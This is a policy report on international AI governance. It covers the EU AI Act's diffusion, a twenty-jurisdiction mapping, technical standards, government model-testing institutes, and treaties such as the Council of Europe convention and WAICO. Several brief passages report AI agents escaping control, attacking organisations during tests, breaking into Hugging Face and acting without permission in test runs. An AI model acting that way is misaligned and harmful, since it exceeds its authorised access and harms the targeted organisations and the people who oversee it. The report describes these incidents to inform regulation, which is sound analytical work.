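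Vietnam and Kazakhstan have borrowed the part of the EU's AI Act that classifies uses of AI by risk. In a sample that includes neither country, Schwab and colleagues find that other jurisdictions have also adopted the EU's high-risk category, but that none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. A government can apply rules for hiring software to employers in its own territory, whereas rules for models would apply mostly to companies in California and Hangzhou.

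Brazil's bill would go further by legally requiring developers to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents. Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted similar bills, but none of the four bills had passed by the end of July 2026. Chile's bill shows how hard it can be to copy foreign rules. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text closely followed the EU's Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the text at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

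Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, suggests a better description of how AI rules spread than the Brussels effect. He sees the EU's Act as one approach among several, which other governments learn from while trying their own. The Korean law fits this description well because it combines a European structure with an American threshold and Korean fines.

### Rules that travel with Chinese infrastructure

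China's AI rules have little legal reach abroad, so a company running a chatbot in a Huawei data centre in Nairobi doesn't have to register it in Beijing. But a Chinese model keeps the political slant of its training wherever it runs, so some effects of China's content rules still reach users abroad.

A supplier could also use a country's dependence as leverage. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, predicts that countries that failed to secure enough computing power will accept Chinese-built AI infrastructure when demand becomes urgent, and become locked into Chinese systems. A government that depended on one supplier for its data centres, cloud and repairs would hesitate to pass a law that the supplier or its government disliked. Huawei makes too few AI chips for Leicht's prediction to come true on a large scale soon.

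Governments can also copy Chinese rules without buying Chinese equipment. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law resembles China's 2017 law in requiring some companies to store data locally and remove banned content. But Viettel, Vietnam's largest mobile operator, chose Ericsson and Nokia over Huawei for its first 5G stations in 2019. The law suited a one-party state that already wanted tighter control of the internet. Researchers who count similar laws in countries with Huawei equipment therefore need to consider whether those governments would have passed the laws without it.

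### American pressure and state laws

The Trump administration mostly wants other countries to regulate less, and it can use access to the American market to persuade them. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief for the EU to changes in its digital rules. In April 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI.

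Such threats can outweigh the benefits of an AI law, especially for a small country. If a country exports $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, a tariff increase of five percentage points would put about $1 billion a year at stake. Few governments would expect to gain that much from stricter documentation rules for chatbots. Exporters of cars or clothing, who otherwise have no interest in AI rules, would then lobby against the law.

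The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules is the most disputed example. World Commerce Review argues that the timing suggests a lack of readiness was not the only reason, since the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies had objected. But it also finds that the pressure had support in member states and within the Commission. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* adds that the new Commission had taken office promising simpler rules and more competitiveness. The missing technical standards were also a real problem, so American pressure probably made an already likely delay easier to agree on.

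US pressure has also been selective. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, South Korea promised the United States that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. South Korea's AI law still took effect two months later. Helberg's complaint also concerned competition rules, and it did not stop the Commission from enforcing its rules for general-purpose models that August.

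Within the United States, strict states may set a minimum for the whole country. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a company has little reason to write a weaker one for other states when people there can read the California version. New York followed California's approach, which reduced the cost of complying with both. Once Illinois requires independent audits of models, the findings will cover the same models that people in other states use.

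Rules on the use of AI spread less easily between states. An employer, for example, can limit notices about automated hiring to applicants in Colorado. Texas also has an AI law, which took effect on the same day as California's, according to BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*. A national minimum set by state laws will therefore cover frontier developers better than employers and landlords, and Congress could still override it.

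US state laws may even apply to AI systems used in the EU if there is a sufficient link to the state, such as the provider's headquarters, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. This gives California an advantage over the EU, because several of the leading developers are based there.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

A mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, provides the fullest evidence on what countries outside the United States and China have written into their AI rules. It covers Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the EU. The team chose them for regional spread and for the languages it could read, so they are not a representative sample.

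Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They left out military rules and companies' voluntary promises. They recorded who had to do what, how binding the duty was and the consequences of ignoring it. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. An AI model helped with about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

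The search produced 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, in four areas:

| Area | Provisions found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | In 16 jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluating models and checking claims | 136, in 16 jurisdictions | Only six are binding, and 90 provide for self-assessment |
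| Bans and monitoring | 183, of which 127 are bans | 56 percent of the bans do not mention how anyone would detect a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 | Only three set both a deadline and a penalty |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, possibly because the summary table lists evaluation rules for Taiwan while the text reports none. Only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of them. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

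According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as such a requirement. That article mainly directs companies to try to have high-impact AI certified before offering it. This is much weaker than the EU's requirement to test a model for dangerous behaviour, so Korea is at most a partial exception.

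The bans also focus mainly on use. Ninety forbid particular uses of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and only 24 forbid a system from having a particular ability. Police and courts already know how to deal with people who misuse a tool, but hardly any country has an existing law that could stop a company from training a model that can help design a biological weapon.

The study took its four areas partly from the EU's own Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Its counts also measure how much governments have written, which can differ a lot from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the team that companies read ministry guidance as meaning "obey". Banks in the Emirates treat their central bank's AI guidance much the same way, because they could lose their licence for ignoring it. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency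 merely recommended it.

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that domestic rules in middle powers never had more than a marginal influence on frontier developers, and that trying to constrain those developers is now counterproductive. In his view, the EU's AI Act has faltered, Washington will not let foreigners limit American AI development, and technology rules now attract too much political attention to spread quietly the way the GDPR did. He wants middle powers to concentrate on how their own companies and public services use AI.

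Outside the EU, the mapping mostly supports him. Schwab and colleagues note that the twenty jurisdictions have already made the change he recommends, since most of their rules concern purchasing, public services, online platforms and banks. But a study of legal texts cannot show whether the EU's rules for developers work. That depends on cases such as the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. If the Commission forces either company to change how it tests models, the change will probably apply to models used worldwide.

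Rules on use can also influence developers indirectly. Japan's purchasing guideline of June 2026 requires checks before a government office starts using a generative AI system, and again after a major update to the model. The guideline binds only suppliers to the Japanese government, but a developer that wants those contracts has to provide the evidence for the checks. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would lose far more business by refusing. Eleven jurisdictions already have a public body that evaluates AI, although only the EU's can act on what it finds. The others could start by keeping models that fail their tests out of government offices, without a new treaty or US consent.

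## Technical standards and model testing

Governments can often use technical standards to decide what evidence to accept about an AI system. A technical standard is a published specification for building, testing or managing something. Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. They can then bind suppliers in countries that had no part in writing them.

### How a specification becomes a rule

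Most standards begin in a committee. Engineers, researchers and sometimes officials propose a text, debate it and agree on a version, sometimes by voting (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). EN 18286, the first standard for the EU's AI Act, has since completed most of the process from draft to rule. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control, document and maintain high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

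CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission, which checks that each such standard matches the law, published the reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October. Companies that follow the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so a regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong.

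Suppose an Indian company sells hiring software to a German employer. It needs a quality management system by 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply to hiring. It could design its own, but if the employer's contract requires EN 18286, it has little choice. It would probably use the same procedures for customers in Dubai.

The presumption covers only Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one of the first building blocks, with others to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. EN 18286 does not help OpenAI or Mistral with their duties as developers of general-purpose models.

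ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, appeared in December 2023. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews the results. An outside auditor can then check the company's records and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, which appeared in July 2025, sets requirements for the auditors.

A certificate confirms that a company has suitable procedures, which is much weaker than showing that its models are safe. Anthropic, for example, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests.

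The Europeans could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing their own standard. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains one difficulty: ISO/IEC guidelines forbid committees to address legal compliance, in case their standards become barriers to trade. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore lets each organisation set its own goals, while the AI Act requires protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A company with the international certificate has done some of the work the Act requires, but the certificate gives it no legal presumption of compliance.

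### The committees and their documents

| Body | Who decides | Main AI document | How it can become binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001 | Contracts and national adoption |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | EN 18286 | Reference in the Official Journal |
| NIST | A US government agency, after public comment | AI Risk Management Framework | State laws and contracts |
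| China's national committees | Officials, institutes and companies | Standards for generative AI and large models | Filing with the internet regulator |

SC 42, the international committee, had 49 voting members and 26 observers in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About a third of its members were developing countries. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, including a series on testing AI systems and a project on reporting AI incidents.

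JTC 21, its European counterpart, had a harder task because it had to turn a law into engineering practice by a deadline, which it missed. Adam Leon Smith, an expert on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, the need for agreement in a very large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no international standard covered. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version.

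They also set up a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. EN 18286 still came too late for the original deadline of August 2026.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank might assign responsibility for its loan software, list whom the software could harm, measure error rates for different groups of applicants, and then decide whether to fix it or stop using it. NIST issues no certificates, but Texas gives companies a legal defence if they substantially comply with the framework's 2024 supplement on generative AI.

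NIST is a US government agency, so a new administration can change its documents. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. An American president could not do that to ISO/IEC 42001, which needs the support of dozens of national standards bodies.

China connects its standards to its rules most directly. Its planners had identified 344 AI standards by December 2025, 64 more than in July, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European-funded office that follows Chinese standards. Three of the standards published that month set out how to evaluate large models, in support of the binding rules on generative AI and deep synthesis.

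TC260, China's committee on cybersecurity standards, goes further and sets pass marks. Its 2024 requirements for generative AI call for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. They also call for at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. Without the second test, a developer could pass by making its model refuse everything. The requirements were nominally voluntary, but developers used them to prepare for the filing that a public chatbot needs.

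### Whether China or American companies dominate

Western officials often worry that China is capturing international standards. Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, argues that the Chinese government still controls its national standards system and uses it for geopolitical goals. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) counts 373 Chinese leadership posts at ISO in 2023, up from 21 in 1998. But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of the posts.

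China does not appear to dominate the AI committee either. According to SESEC, more than 100 of the committee's experts are Chinese; the committee puts its total at over 800. Chinese experts have led six of its 40 published documents (15 percent) and five of its 61 active projects (8 percent). Of the 19 posts on its September 2025 list of officers, Americans and Irish experts held four each, Japanese experts three and a Chinese expert one.

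SESEC's December 2025 account lists two more posts for China, including chair of the data group, a post the September list assigns to an American. Even if SESEC is right, China would have about as many posts as the United States. An American, Wael Diab, has chaired the whole committee since it began, and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027. A chair can influence the agenda and the pace of work but cannot outvote the members.

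Evidence from the telecommunications arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, supports the opposite view. Chinese companies' share of contributions there rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021, and participants complained about large numbers of weak proposals. The United States Studies Centre attributes China's influence there partly to the ITU arm's different structure and weaker procedures, so this evidence is a poor guide to China's influence in ISO.

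Companies' influence is harder to measure, because ISO and IEC record experts by country rather than by employer. A multinational can pay for experts in several national delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted JTC 21's members in January 2025 and found that more than half represented companies or consultancies and about 9 percent represented civil society. Many of the companies were European, so the count is better evidence of business influence than of American dominance.

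The European consumer body ANEC represented consumers in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Outsiders still find it hard to see who argued for what. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission to make this more transparent after a complaint.

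Chinese companies have the most influence in China's own committees. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the companies leading work on a new standard for judging how well companies use AI, and Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of the large-model series.

### Governments that test models

Standards committees move too slowly to keep up with each new model, so several governments have set up institutes to test the models directly.

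| | Testing body | Power over a model that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | None |
| United States | CAISI, part of NIST | None of its own, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports |
| EU | AI Office | Can demand access, changes or withdrawal |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, at a state research centre | None |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at a university | None |
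| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions | None |

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in 2023. The institute usually tests models before release, by agreement with their developers. In 2025 Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both changes reflected a turn towards national security questions, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

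An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may lose pre-release access to the next model if it criticises the current one too publicly. Most institutes also work in countries that host no frontier developer, so even with legal powers they could only keep a model off their own market. Separating testing from enforcement may encourage engineers to speak more openly, because the tester cannot fine them. But it leaves the developer to decide whether to release a model unless another authority intervenes, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026.

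### The international network and its joint tests

In November 2024, testing bodies from ten jurisdictions met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India were not members. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members dropped "safety" from the name, as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes, and named the network after the work they could still agree to do together.

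The network's first joint exercise was a small trial by the American, British and Singaporean institutes on Meta's Llama 3.1. The second, in early 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, then had people and another AI model judge the answers. Safeguards varied between languages, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human judges. A government that relies on English test results may therefore overestimate how safe a model is for its own citizens.

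In July 2025 the network moved on to AI agents. One group of institutes tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another tested cyber skills. They mainly wanted to learn how the set-up of a test affects its result, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a test computer on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 percent. One that allows ten will report:

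1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Both would be right, but a minister who compared the two figures might think they described different models.

### Why test methods can spread faster than laws

An institute can adopt a better test in weeks, without a vote in parliament. Britain's institute offers its testing software, Inspect, for free, so an engineer in Nairobi can run the same test on the same open-weight model as the institute. If the results differ, the two teams can look for the cause. Countries can agree on testing details, such as how many attempts an AI agent should get at a task, even if they disagree about fines, free speech or copyright.

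Governments can also connect documents that they do not want to merge. Singapore has published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the requirements of its AI Verify testing framework with those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has met one set can use the table to see what it still has to do to meet the other.

Getting the institutes' methods into formal standards is harder. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) finds that members of SC 42 mostly lack the institutes' deep technical knowledge of AI, yet the institutes had taken little part in the committee. An institute has to work through its country's only ISO member body. ISO, IEC and the European bodies also usually charge for finished standards, which is an obstacle for poorer countries.

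### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Two of the best documents to compare are NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI and the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. Both are voluntary, and their lists of risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, false answers, discrimination and leaks of personal data. The Chinese framework also covers loss of human control over AI. NIST's supplement has no separate category for this, but California's SB 53 covers it.

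The two countries also share some international standards. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025), and Chinese experts lead SC 42's work on guidance for the risks of generative AI. But national versions of a standard can differ in content. The Alibaba Cloud drafters of a matching Chinese standard plan to keep the international framework but change much of the technical detail. Many of their colleagues wanted to publish the national version first.

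Chinese and US tests differ most on political content. China tests whether a model avoids material that threatens state power, while CAISI has counted repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives as a fault. On some questions, the same answer would therefore help a model pass China's tests and count against it in CAISI's.

Tests for cyberattacks and dangerous biology are a more promising subject for the exchange of testing practices that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects, because neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have these abilities. Sharing the test questions would be risky, since a good question about making a pathogen can reveal dangerous knowledge, and a good cyber test can reveal what a government knows how to attack. The two sides could more safely compare how they run the tests, including which tools they give an agent, how many attempts they allow and who marks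 the result.

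## International organisations and agreements

Engineers can compare test methods without a treaty, but only governments can promise one another to admit inspectors, report accidents or respect a ban. Governments discuss such promises at the United Nations, the Council of Europe, the G7, a series of AI summits and a new Chinese-led organisation. None of these forums can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

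### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership. In 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation and AI governance, as JURIST's *UN secretary general discusses future of AI accountability* explains. The Compact called for two new bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. Its 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They report once a year, but they are not allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt, and they don't cover military AI. The panel could most help governments that have no testing institute and would otherwise have to trust what suppliers tell them. The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United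 States and Paraguay against.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments that companies and researchers also attend. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. American officials argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to Reuters reporting in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, so neither side had to give way. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

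UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that month that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN comes closest to giving every nation a seat, but Taiwan, which makes almost all leading AI chips, is not a member.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Governments that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If an algorithm helps to refuse someone a disability benefit, for example, that person must be able to get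 enough information to contest the decision.

The treaty does not cover national defence or most research before a system's release, and governments may exempt work that protects their national security. Public authorities must follow its rules, but each government decides whether to apply them to private companies or address the risks from companies in another way. The EU made a declaration on this choice when it ratified, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU already regulates companies through its AI Act, but a government that prefers voluntary commitments could argue that these are enough.

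The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but this does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member. In June 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database still showed no date of entry into force for the EU. Non-members that have signed include Canada, Japan and Israel. The United States also signed, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported, while Joe Biden was president. Ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and President Trump is unlikely to ask for one.

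Few countries outside Europe helped to write the text. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states in the negotiations, five of them Latin American and nearly all the others rich countries such as the United States, Japan and Australia. No state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

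A country that missed the negotiations can join only after the treaty takes effect and all existing parties agree to invite it. Kenya, for instance, would have to accept a text it had no chance to change. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whose work Schwab and colleagues cite, find that international AI governance often sidelines the priorities of such countries. They consider national and regional strategies the most practical way to correct this.

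### The G7, the OECD and the AI summits

In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima Process. It produced eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing the most advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting scheme in which companies answer the same questions about how they find risks, test their models and protect them from theft.

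About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round of OECD reporting, but no leading Chinese developer did. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, could use them to compare what two suppliers claim to do, but not to confirm that they do it.

The AI summits have brought the United States and China together more often. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, both countries, 26 others and the EU signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement.

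Both signed again in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 other countries and organisations. The New Delhi declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading AI's benefits, so signatories committed to little. Over four summits, the number of signatories grew while the documents focused less on the dangers that had prompted the first summit.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

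Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. President Xi promoted it that autumn at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies, and said it could set governance rules, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. A conference that opened there the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Most of those represented had therefore not signed the agreement.

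SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight countries that joined WAICO soon afterwards. Of the 37 members it names, 16 are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa. WAICO had a 38th member by November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

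SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. By a rough count, their share of the population is closer to 40 percent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the first signatories. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on SESEC's list either, although all three belong to BRICS with China. Countries can sign both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention, as Georgia has done.

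WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its three priorities are training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. None of these involves inspecting developers or punishing members.

The organisation could still spread Chinese rules. If WAICO trains Zambian health officials on Chinese models and then introduces them to a supplier, the officials may write a tender around the models and technical standards they already know. Other suppliers would then have to meet those standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will become genuinely pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Much will depend on who pays for the training and who runs the Secretariat. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote.

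China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The agreement may not have taken effect yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the starting date for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, but that date may apply only to the decree.

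### What the two leaders want and what they have signed

China's official *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as a potential "international public good" that brings opportunities and risks. It supports a central role for the UN, common technical standards and help for developing countries.

Xi took up these themes in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also called for AI to stay under human control and opposed stretching national security to cover AI. This objection is a clear criticism of American chip controls.

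Trump took the opposite view at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but accepted that it had bad elements that needed careful management. The two leaders both accept that AI carries risks, but they disagree about whether an international body should have a say in managing them.

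Each country's position suits its interests. The United States has most of the frontier developers, so global rules would restrict its companies more than anyone else's. China gains influence from organisations in which developing countries have a large majority. But it also puts great weight on national sovereignty, which SESEC identifies as one of the principles behind WAICO. Neither government has offered to let an international body inspect its developers.

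Washington supports some international agreements on AI. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration aims to protect sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains, which helps American companies keep their lead rather than limiting what they build.

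| Agreement or decision | Binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | Signed | Signed |
| Hiroshima Process, 2023 | No | Member | Not a member |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, once in force | Signed | Not signed |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | Refused | Signed |
| Members of the UN panel, 2026 | No duties for states | Voted against | Voted for |
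| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | Signed | Signed |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Yes, once in force | Not signed | Signed and ratified |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | No | Signed | Not signed |

The United States and China have not joined any binding agreement on AI together, and their own plan for an incident channel is only a political understanding.

### Proposals for stronger institutions

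Several researchers have used the governance of nuclear weapons as a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes three international institutions that all offer access to advanced chips as a reward for taking part.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would share the benefits of AI and check that members follow agreed safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar dual role, helping countries to use nuclear energy and checking that they do not divert material to weapons. The AI agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes. The institutes would first evaluate models together, governments would then agree on safeguards, and the agency would later monitor compliance and inspect data centres.

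One possible method is to send a coded question to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody has reported. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for such a run. If an auditor questions 300 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The auditor can check only registered chips, however, so smuggled ones would escape. A finished model is also much easier to hide than uranium, because it is a file that anyone with access can copy. But inspectors would have fewer companies to watch than in the nuclear trade, where Belfield finds between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that suppliers control. He accepts that inspections based on computing power would matter less if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers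 could spread a training run over many sites.

An international AI inspection agency would need both the United States and China to admit its inspectors. The two countries host about 82 percent of the world's AI compute, so an agency without them could inspect less than a fifth of it and would miss every frontier developer. Other governments could still train inspectors, agree on methods and practise in their own data centres. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that middle powers cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, but can build the practical systems that such treaties would need.

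In the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would similarly let a country import advanced chips only if the inspection agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Each chip would first get a unique identity in a shared register. Random audits would then track chips from owner to owner, and later chips might have tracking features built in.

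This plan depends mostly on the United States, which already controls exports of Nvidia's chips. It would have to follow shared rules where it can now decide alone, and allow sales to any certified country, possibly including China. China could not block the agreement at first, because Huawei makes too few chips to offer other countries an alternative. But China would probably treat the agreement as a blockade unless it had a fair chance of qualifying, and its consent would matter more as its factories improved. Importing countries could start a register without the United States or China, and Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chips is a small step towards one. India refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and many governments might consider a chip agreement unfair too.

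Belfield's third institution would combine frontier training runs in a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, at highly secure sites. He argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or single states. It would start with a pilot and reach agreements with adversaries only at the end. Until then, Beijing might see it as an attempt to win a decisive advantage.

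The plan needs money and leadership from the US government, which now leaves AI development to private companies. Leicht's $500 billion project is the closest version that other countries could start by themselves, but it would still need American chips. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build.

### Rules after a crisis or through practice

Chatham House doubts that governments will agree to binding coordination in normal times. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of its argument, private companies hold the data on what their models can do, rivalry prevents firm commitments, and international institutions could not enforce them. Coordination would become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it could build on existing institutions.

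The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a treaty that obliges them to warn one another of nuclear accidents. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the talks.

AI has so far caused only smaller shocks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that they also targeted an Australian government portal. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents acting without permission in ten of its own test runs. The European Commission asked questions about these events, but they did not lead to treaty negotiations. This is consistent with Chatham House's view but supports it only weakly, because the incidents were far less harmful than Chernobyl.

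Schwab and colleagues attribute the opposing view, that voluntary practice can become rules, to a 2026 paper by Hodes. Hodes agrees that coordination has structural problems, but expects companies and governments to move from promises to shared assessments and common standards. In this view, customers would eventually demand compliance, and refusing would become too expensive.

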